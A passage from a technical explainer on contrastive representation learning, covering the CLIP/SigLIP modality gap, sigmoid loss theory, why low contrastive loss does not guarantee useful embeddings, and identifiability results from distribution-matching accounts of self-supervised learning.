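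Others attribute the gap to differences in the information that images and captions contain. A caption such as "a dog on grass" fits many photographs, so its embedding cannot match all of them exactly. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists this explanation alongside insufficient training and the contrastive loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained in an idealized experiment designed to remove the earlier proposed causes, including mismatched pairs. It attributes the gap to contrastive training. The simulation by Liang and colleagues had suggested otherwise, and no single account yet explains all these results.

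### Whether closing the gap helps

Liang and colleagues also shifted CLIP's embeddings to widen or narrow the gap and measured zero-shot accuracy:

| Dataset | Original gap | Best gap found | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 90.81% | Wider |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.58% | 67.37% | Narrower |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 54.10% | 56.45% | Narrower |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.89% | 53.96% | Wider |
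| HatefulMemes | 58.00% | 58.11% | Wider |

These are the best results over a range of shifts, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance. Later results are no more consistent. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) found that steadily shrinking the gap did not reliably improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the margins between classes.

Chowers and colleagues show that a shift perpendicular to all the differences between captions leaves an image's nearest caption the same, because it changes the image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount. The measured gap is not exactly perpendicular to these differences, which may explain why ordinary shifts change accuracy. When Chowers and colleagues removed the part of the gap that lay along the captions' main directions of variation and shifted by the rest, accuracy stayed the same.

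Their shift did make the predictions more robust. When noise moves two captions in opposite directions, its effect on the comparison is proportional to the image's distance from their midpoint. Suppose that distance is 1.08, with a component of 0.82 along the gap and 0.7 in other directions. Closing the gap reduces the distance to 0.7 and the effect of the noise by 35%, without changing the difference between the captions. In tests on several models, closing the gap made predictions more stable under random noise and when the embeddings were stored at lower precision. It also raised accuracy when the researchers rephrased the answers in a visual question-answering test.

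The gap matters more when a search ranks images and texts together. In the arrangement above, the gap adds h² to a text query's similarity with every text and subtracts h² from its similarity with every image. With h = 0.41, a relevant image can rank below an irrelevant text unless its content similarity is at least 0.40 higher. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) subtracted the mean image embedding from images and the mean text embedding from texts, which significantly improved this kind of search. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) links a smaller gap to better clustering.

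Preserving the gap can also help when a model learns new tasks one after another. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which shares its title with Liang and colleagues' paper, found that ordinary fine-tuning widened CLIP's gap and lowered final accuracy. Limiting how much the gap changed helped, but keeping it fixed stopped the model from learning much.

### A separate decision for every pair

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces the softmax with a yes-or-no question about every image and caption in the batch: do they match? With s_ij for the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss is proportional to

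$$L=\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-t(s_{ii}-c)}\right)+\sum_{i\neq j}\log\left(1+e^{t(s_{ij}-c)}\right)$$

The model learns both the threshold c and the inverse temperature t, which start at 1 and 10. An unrelated pair with similarity 0 therefore has an initial match probability of only 0.00005. This suits a batch in which almost no pairs match and avoids very large early updates.

The push on a non-matching pair now depends only on its own similarity:

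$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t(s_{ij}-c)}}$$

Suppose the matching caption has similarity 0.25 and a wrong one has 0.15, with t = 100 and a threshold c = 0.1. Under the sigmoid loss, the wrong caption receives 99.3% of the maximum push because its similarity is above the threshold. Under InfoNCE at τ = 0.01, it would receive 0.0045%, because the matching caption's similarity is higher by 0.1, which is ten times τ. InfoNCE compares candidates for the same image, while the sigmoid loss applies one threshold to all pairs. The sigmoid loss has no sum over candidates, so each pair can be processed separately.

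Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, worked out which embeddings can bring this loss to zero when t and c are trainable. The requirement is that, for some margin m > 0,

$$s_{ii}\geq c+m,\qquad s_{ij}\leq c-m\quad(i\neq j)$$

Raising t then makes every term as small as desired, even if matching embeddings do not coincide and the embeddings are not uniform. InfoNCE with a trainable temperature has a similar condition, except that each image can have its own threshold. Wang and Isola's result differs because they kept the temperature fixed and let the number of negatives grow without limit.

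Trained SigLIP models are far from perfect alignment. The embeddings of matching images and captions are almost perpendicular, though still closer on average than those of non-matching pairs. On ImageNet, Bangachev and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.095 to 0.138 for matching pairs and −0.038 to −0.002 for non-matching ones. For one of the smaller models, the average squared distances were 1.81 and 2.06, respectively.

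Bangachev and colleagues also proved that a gap is unavoidable if all matching similarities are positive, all non-matching ones are negative, and there are at least d + 2 pairs in d dimensions. A flat boundary through the origin then separates all the images from all but at most d captions. With ten billion pairs and about a thousand dimensions, it separates the images from nearly every caption. They regard the gap as natural because images and texts contain different information, while Chowers and colleagues call it a bug if robustness matters.

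A flat boundary perfectly separated the images from the captions in all eight SigLIP models tested. But the theorem does not fully explain this, because at least 5% of the non-matching pairs in every model had positive similarities, which violates the theorem's assumption.

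## What a low loss does and does not guarantee about the embeddings

An encoder could place the embeddings of two cat photographs and two dog photographs at four equally spaced points on a circle, with both views of each photograph at the same point. A straight line separates the cats from the dogs if the cats are neighbours, at 0 and 90 degrees, but not if they are opposite each other, at 0 and 180 degrees, where the best linear classifier gets one of the four photographs wrong. Both arrangements have an alignment loss of 0 and a uniformity loss of −1.35, because neither loss depends on which photograph is at which point.

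Wang and Liu drew a similar picture to show that InfoNCE doesn't change when two images, each with its views, trade places. VICReg's loss, W₂ and SIGReg don't change under this swap either.

With four photographs, only two of the six possible arrangements of the species fail. With many images, almost all of them do. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, proved this for two equally common classes and augmentations that never produce the same view from two different images. For any encoder, they show, there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher but whose linear probe does little better than guessing, provided the number of images is large compared with the number of dimensions. They build it by shuffling which image gets which embedding. (If embeddings must have length one, the proof also needs every image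 to go through the same random augmentation procedure.)

After a random shuffle, even the best linear classifier will almost certainly get at least 40% of the images wrong, because linear classifiers can produce so few of the possible ways to divide the images. There are about 2^50,000 ways to divide 50,000 images into two classes, and a linear classifier in 128 dimensions can produce at most about 2^1,290 of them.

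Trained encoders do far better than a low loss guarantees, so something other than the value of the loss must favour useful arrangements of the embeddings. Researchers have proposed two candidates: overlap between the augmentations of different images, and the inductive biases of the network and its optimizer.

### Overlapping augmentations

Suppose that some close-up crops of the two cats show only grey fur and look the same. The encoder has to give these crops one embedding, and alignment pulls the embeddings of both cats' other views towards it, so the two cats' embeddings can no longer move independently.

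In the circle example, suppose the two views in 10% of positive pairs lie at the points of different animals of the same species. The alignment loss is then 0.2 if the cats are neighbours (at squared distance 2) and 0.4 if they are opposite (at squared distance 4). The uniformity loss does not change, so the total loss is now lower for the useful arrangement, in which the cats are neighbours.

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a theorem. It defines an *augmentation graph* whose points are all the views that any possible image could produce. Each edge's weight is the probability that its two views occur together as a positive pair. Images of two very different French bulldogs may share no views, but a chain of images of intermediate bulldogs can connect them.

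The spectral contrastive loss fits the dot products of embeddings to the normalized edge weights of this graph. Its best k-dimensional solution is the k leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these weights, up to changes that don't affect a linear probe. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing a graph into groups, uses the same eigenvectors. If no view of a cat is connected to a view of a dog, the leading eigenvectors can separate the two species exactly.

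The theorem bounds the error of the linear probe using two quantities. The first, α, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only a single view. It is small if views rarely lose the information about the class. The other, ρ, measures how well connected the graph is within its natural groups. To compute it, divide all the views into k/2 groups and find, for each group, the fraction of its edge weight that leads outside. Then choose the division for which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible. That fraction is ρ. If k is at least twice the number of classes, then up to constants and logarithms

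$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}$$

With α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.01. With ρ = 0.01, it is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Good augmentations must therefore be strong enough to connect images of the same class but too weak to connect different classes. If the augmentation adds a small amount of random noise, ρ grows at least in proportion to the amount of noise.

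### How much overlap there is in practice

Saunshi and colleagues tested for overlap by training a ResNet-18 to recognize which image a view came from. For each class in CIFAR-10, the network had to choose among all 5,000 training images of that class, using new views from SimCLR's augmentations. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, so these images share hardly any views. With so little overlap, they calculate, the guarantee is informative only if the encoder's loss exceeds its minimum by no more than about the square of the identification error, which is 0.000025 for an error of 0.5%.

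This doesn't refute the theorem's assumption, which concerns all possible images. HaoChen and colleagues had already pointed out that two images in a training set almost never share a view, and that images of two easily distinguished cats may still be linked through millions of possible cat images that nobody has taken. But overlap alone is not a complete explanation, because the network must also generalize to images it has never seen. The theorem for finite training sets assumes a limited family of networks for this reason.

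The requirement on k is also hard to meet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the theorem requires at least 2,000 dimensions, while SimCLR computes its loss on 128-dimensional embeddings.

### The preferences of the network

Saunshi and colleagues also built an example in which no two inputs share a view. Each input is a list of numbers that are all 1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. The augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by the same random number between 0 and 1. The signs stay the same, so anyone can recover the original input from a view.

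| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal encoder | 4.939 | 100% |
| Shuffled encoder | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two rows are possible solutions that nobody trained. Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss is the most accurate. A linear encoder can't take the sign of a number, so it can't undo the random scaling. Two views of a scaled coordinate have a correlation of only 0.75, but the coordinates that determine the label match exactly across views. The linear encoder therefore does best by using the label coordinates. The two-layer network is flexible enough to find other solutions. Weight decay hardly changed its loss but raised its accuracy by 15 points, so accuracy depends on the training procedure as well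 as the architecture.

A low loss also failed to guarantee useful embeddings in an experiment with images. Saunshi and colleagues added to each CIFAR-10 image a few pseudorandom pixels that identified the image and were preserved by augmentation. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but probes trained on their embeddings did little better than guessing. The ResNet did not use the extra pixels, and its accuracy did not suffer. The losses were measured on images outside the training set, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the result.

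With SimCLR's normal augmentations and no added pixels, the three architectures behaved much alike. Architecture may still matter in this setting, because a deliberately adversarial training procedure, with a slightly modified ResNet, produced an encoder with a low loss and poor accuracy under the same augmentations. Ordinary training happens to avoid such solutions.

One result on text is hard to reconcile with the overlap account. On news articles in four topics, a model that averages word embeddings reached about 90% accuracy. When the views were the first and second halves of an article, a recurrent network and a transformer both reached a low loss but failed to classify the topics. Allowing the whole article as a third kind of view fixed both models, even though it makes two articles less likely to share a view. Saunshi and colleagues do not explain why.

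The two accounts can be combined. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a network of limited capacity recovers only the groupings in the data that suit its architecture. The embedding then needs far fewer dimensions than there are groups, so the embedding dimension k no longer has to be unrealistically large.

### Comparison with supervised training

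Another way to test how much class structure contrastive training produces is to add labels to the loss and see what changes. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) does this with a "negatives-only" supervised loss, which uses labels only to remove false negatives. This loss doesn't push images of different cats apart, but it doesn't pull them together either. The usual supervised contrastive loss does pull them together, because it also treats every image of the same class as a positive.

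ResNet-50 encoders were trained with the same starting weights, batches and augmentations, then compared using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how closely two encoders agree on which images are similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the CKA between the self-supervised encoder and the negatives-only one was 0.87. Between the self-supervised encoder and the one trained with the usual supervised contrastive loss, it was 0.043. The table shows linear probe accuracy.

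| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 90.16% | 65.30% | 44.61% |
| Negatives-only supervised | 94.09% | 72.60% | 45.79% |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.67% | 76.00% | 48.73% |
| Ordinary classification | 93.39% | 74.00% | 52.57% |

The agreement was stronger with more classes, as expected, because fewer negatives are then false. Luthra and others had already shown that, for any encoder, the gap between the two losses shrinks in proportion to 1/C, where C is the number of classes.

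With many classes, the small gap between the self-supervised and negatives-only losses also limits how much the labels can matter, so it doesn't prove that contrastive training contains hidden supervision. If no two images share a view, shuffling which image gets which embedding leaves the self-supervised loss unchanged. The negatives-only loss stays close to the self-supervised loss when there are many classes, so shuffling can't raise it much either. Labels make more difference in the example with four animals. At τ = 0.5, with the decoupled form of the loss that Luthra and colleagues used, the negatives-only loss is −1.87 if the cats are neighbours and −1.31 if they are opposite, while the loss without labels is −1.24 in both cases. With 1,000 classes, this preference would nearly vanish. The high CKA therefore shows that the same network learns similar embeddings from two similar losses,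 but it doesn't show that the loss itself creates the classes.

Luthra and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the agreement, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially during training. At τ = 0.1, with their batch size of 1,024 and full learning rate, this factor grows about 17-fold per epoch on 50,000 images. They acknowledge that the bound soon guarantees nothing. In the experiments, agreement also declined with much longer training.

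### Recovering the factors behind the data

A stronger guarantee is possible if one assumes more about where the data come from. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, suppose that each image is produced from a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour. Write z for the vector of factors and g for the process that turns factors into an image. They assume that

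- z is uniformly distributed on a hypersphere;
- g never turns two different vectors of factors into the same image;
- the factors z̃ of the positive view follow a *von Mises–Fisher distribution* around z, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with density proportional to exp(κ zᵀz̃).

Under these assumptions, an encoder that minimizes InfoNCE with infinitely many negatives recovers the factors up to rotation, reflection and scaling. Researchers call this kind of result *identifiability*.

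The proof starts from the limit that Wang and Isola derived. Let h(z) be the embedding of the image made from z. Up to a constant, the limit of the loss is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives and the one implied by the embeddings, which is proportional to exp(h(z)ᵀh(z̃)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The dot products of the embeddings must then be proportional to those of the factors, and a smooth map of the sphere that preserves dot products must be a rotation or reflection.

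If the four points on the circle are the only possible values of z and κ = 2, a positive has the same factors as the anchor 78% of the time, those of each neighbour 10% of the time, and those of the opposite point 1% of the time. At τ = 0.5, embeddings that preserve the points' order around the circle have a cross-entropy of 0.73. Swapping two neighbours raises it to 0.91, because the two members of a positive pair sometimes come from neighbouring points. This is the kind of overlap that HaoChen and colleagues rely on.

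All three assumptions fail for real photographs. Some kinds of object are far more common than others, so the factors are not uniform. Different scenes can produce the same image, for example when one object hides another. The most serious failure is in the positives, because cropping and recolouring change a photograph's framing and colours a great deal but never turn a cat into a dog. The von Mises–Fisher distribution varies equally in all directions around z, so it would sometimes change the species too. If species never changes within a pair, the loss contains no information about which species should be neighbours.

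Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match their assumptions exactly. In controlled experiments, however, they recovered the factors up to a linear map and a shift even when the assumed distribution of positives was badly wrong. The proof does not explain this robustness, but the network's inductive biases may contribute to it. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this explanation. When its condition on the diversity of the sampled data fails, the contrastive loss cannot determine the geometry of the factors with any amount of data, unless the network's structure rules out the wrong solutions.

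### Alignment as likelihood and uniformity as entropy

The result for InfoNCE depends on one particular model of positive pairs. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, treat the model as a choice and derive several methods from it. Let R(z, z′) be the actual distribution of pairs of embeddings and P(z, z′) the distribution that the designer assumes. Training should make the two equal. The standard measure of their mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

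$$D_{KL}(R\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log\frac{R(z,z')}{P(z,z')}\right]$$

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, and −E[log R] is by definition the entropy H of R. Changing the sign gives

$$-D_{KL}(R\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\log P(z,z')\right]+H(z,z')$$

The first term, alignment, is the likelihood of the pairs under the assumed model. If z′ is normally distributed around z with variance σ² under this model, the log-likelihood is the scaled squared distance −‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. A von Mises–Fisher distribution gives a dot product instead of the squared distance. The second term is uniformity.

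Alignment is therefore ideal, and the divergence lowest, when matching embeddings are as spread out as the model specifies, not when they coincide. On a circle with κ = 2, their average cosine should be 0.70.

Many existing losses contain the separate entropies H(z) + H(z′) instead of the joint entropy H(z, z′). This sum exceeds the joint entropy by the mutual information between z and z′. Minimizing such a loss therefore matches distributions and also maximizes mutual information.

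### Three ways to estimate entropy

Nobody can compute the entropy of the embeddings exactly, and Mikulasch and Zenke trace the differences between methods largely to how they estimate it.

A *kernel* estimate uses the same sum of smooth bumps that earlier linked InfoNCE's repulsive term to entropy. If both the bumps and the model of the pairs are von Mises–Fisher distributions, the result is SimCLR's loss with twice the usual weight on repulsion, because it includes two entropies, H(z) + H(z′). If the model instead takes the actual distribution of z′ as given, one entropy cancels and repulsion has its usual weight.

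A *Gaussian* estimate treats the embeddings as normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ. The entropy is then half the logarithm of the determinant of Σ, plus a constant. If the coordinates are only weakly correlated,

$$\log|\Sigma|\approx\sum_i\log\Sigma_{ii}-\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\Sigma_{ij}^2}{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}$$

The first sum rewards variance and the second penalizes correlation, as VICReg's two regularizing terms do, but the match is only approximate. Unlike the log-determinant, VICReg stops rewarding variance once the standard deviation reaches 1. The approximation is also less accurate when coordinates are strongly correlated. For two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the log-determinant is −0.29 and the approximation gives −0.25. If the correlation rises to 1, so that the points lie on a line, the log-determinant falls to minus infinity, while the approximation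 falls only to −1. A loss that used the determinant would therefore resist dimensional collapse much more strongly.

BYOL and SimSiam correspond to a *conditional* estimate. Take the distribution of z as given, so that the objective is the log-likelihood of z′ given z plus the conditional entropy H(z′|z). A trained predictor provides an estimate of that entropy for free, namely the average of −log P(z′|z). Writing sg for the stop-gradient and θ for the predictor's weights, the objective becomes

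$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(z'\mid z)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\mathrm{sg}(\theta)}(z'\mid\mathrm{sg}(z))\right]$$

The two terms always have the same value, so the total is zero, but their gradients differ. Both terms depend on z′ in the same way, so the gradients through z′ cancel, leaving only those through z and the predictor. Training on log P(sg(z′)|z), which is BYOL's loss, gives exactly the same gradients. On this account, the stop-gradient stands in for an entropy term, which would explain how a loss that contains only attraction can spread embeddings out.

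The estimate is accurate only if the predictor keeps up with the encoder. This fits the finding that BYOL works without its moving average if the predictor learns faster, but it fits less well with the low accuracy that Tian and colleagues got on STL-10 when they repeatedly set a linear predictor to its estimated optimum. Mikulasch and Zenke also found no clear entropy estimate behind the way DINO prevents collapse.

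### What made a difference in the experiments

If each of these methods combines a space, an entropy estimate and an optional mutual-information term, each part can be varied separately. Mikulasch and Zenke trained all the combinations, including one based on the distance to nearby embeddings. Each pair of numbers below gives the linear probe accuracy without the mutual-information term, then with it.

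| Space | Entropy estimate | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Kernel | 65.3%, 65.3% | 72.6%, 72.7% |
| Plane | Nearest neighbours | 65.6%, 65.8% | 74.3%, 73.7% |
| Plane | Gaussian | 69.5%, 68.6% | 75.9%, 74.7% |
| Sphere | Kernel | 64.8%, 66.0% | 72.1%, 73.1% |
| Sphere | Nearest neighbours | 64.3%, 64.5% | 72.6%, 73.3% |
| Sphere | Gaussian | 65.4%, 65.4% | 73.0%, 72.3% |

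Maximizing mutual information raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to 1.2 points, and the average change was close to zero. The Gaussian estimate on the plane, where embeddings can have any length, was clearly the best on both datasets. Some of its lead may come from tuning, since Garrido and colleagues nearly closed a similar gap between SimCLR and VICReg by adjusting settings. On CIFAR-10, all the combinations were within about two points of each other.

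Mikulasch and Zenke explain the small effect of mutual information by arguing that maximizing entropy already makes the encoder nearly invertible on real data. An invertible encoder loses no information about its input, so the mutual information is already as high as it can be. They conclude that self-supervised encoders may mostly rearrange the details of the input and discard few of them.

At least one earlier result contradicts the claim that the trained network is invertible. When Chen and colleagues added rotations to SimCLR's augmentations, they could barely predict the rotation from the embedding, which is the output the loss acts on. The trained network was therefore far from invertible with respect to rotation.

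### When matching distributions recovers the factors

Mikulasch and Zenke also prove an identifiability theorem, for data that unfold over time. The encoder must predict the next embedding from earlier ones, and the theorem assumes that

- the true factors and the embeddings are both normally distributed around their predicted values, with a covariance that doesn't depend on the past and has no direction of zero variance;
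- the encoder is invertible on the data;
- the predictions can vary in every direction of the embedding space.

If the two distributions match perfectly, the embeddings equal the true factors up to a linear map and a shift. This holds for any method that achieves the match and, unlike the result of Zimmermann and colleagues, does not require the factors to be uniformly distributed.

The one-dimensional case shows how the proof works. Suppose the true factor z has predicted value p and variance σ², and its embedding h(z) has predicted value m and variance s². Changing variables from z to h(z) relates the two densities:

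$$-\frac{(h(z)-m)^2}{2s^2}+\log h'(z) = -\frac{(z-p)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}$$

The past affects only p and m. Differentiating with respect to the past, and then with respect to z, leaves

$$\frac{h'(z)\,m'}{s^2}=\frac{p'}{\sigma^2}$$

where m′ and p′ are the rates at which the predictions change with the past. Nothing else in the equation depends on z, so the slope h′(z) can't either, and h must be a straight line. If the past had no effect on the predictions, both sides would be zero and h could be anything, which is why the predictions have to vary.

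In a simulation with two factors moving along a nonlinear path, a linear readout of the embeddings explained 94% of the variance of the true factors. That run used the nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy. A method with a stop-gradient recovered the factors only approximately.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training on augmented photographs. A cat remains a cat in both views, so the species factor has zero variance between them, which the first assumption rules out. Each view also has its own crop and colours, which can't be predicted from the other view.

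### A revision of the role of mutual information

In a second paper, *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) address the problem of unpredictable details. They divide the factors into a *signal*, which earlier observations help to predict, and *nuisance*, which earlier observations do not help to predict once the signal is known. The encoder no longer has to be invertible.

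The earlier conclusion about mutual information needs revising, because maximizing it keeps the encoder from discarding part of the signal. Suppose the signal consists of two independent factors and the encoder keeps only one. The kept factor can match the assumed normal distribution perfectly, so the KL divergence is zero even though half the signal is gone. Mutual information still can't determine the geometry of the embeddings, but matching the distribution does. When mutual information and the KL divergence are both at their optimum and the model is Gaussian, a linear readout with a shift recovers the signal exactly.

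Reaching that optimum depends on how the method estimates entropy. In simulations with 15 nuisance factors, Mikulasch and Zenke measured the fraction of the signal's variance that a linear readout could explain:

| Entropy estimate | 5 signal factors | 20 signal factors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, as in SimCLR | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, as in VICReg | 1.00 | 0.98 |
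| Stein | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The Stein method estimates the gradient of the entropy without first estimating a density. The Gaussian estimate had an advantage here because the simulated factors were normally distributed.

Another test used pairs of rendered images in which some factors of the second image depended on those of the first. When the predictable factors were the lighting and the background, three of the four estimates recovered all of them with scores of at least 0.94, but the Gaussian estimate reached only 0.57 for the colour of the spotlight. Some embeddings also retained nuisance information. With the Stein estimate, a linear readout explained 64% of the variance in one coordinate of the object's position, although the other image gave no information about that coordinate. The theorem allows this because, when the embedding has more capacity than the signal needs, it guarantees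 only that the signal is present.
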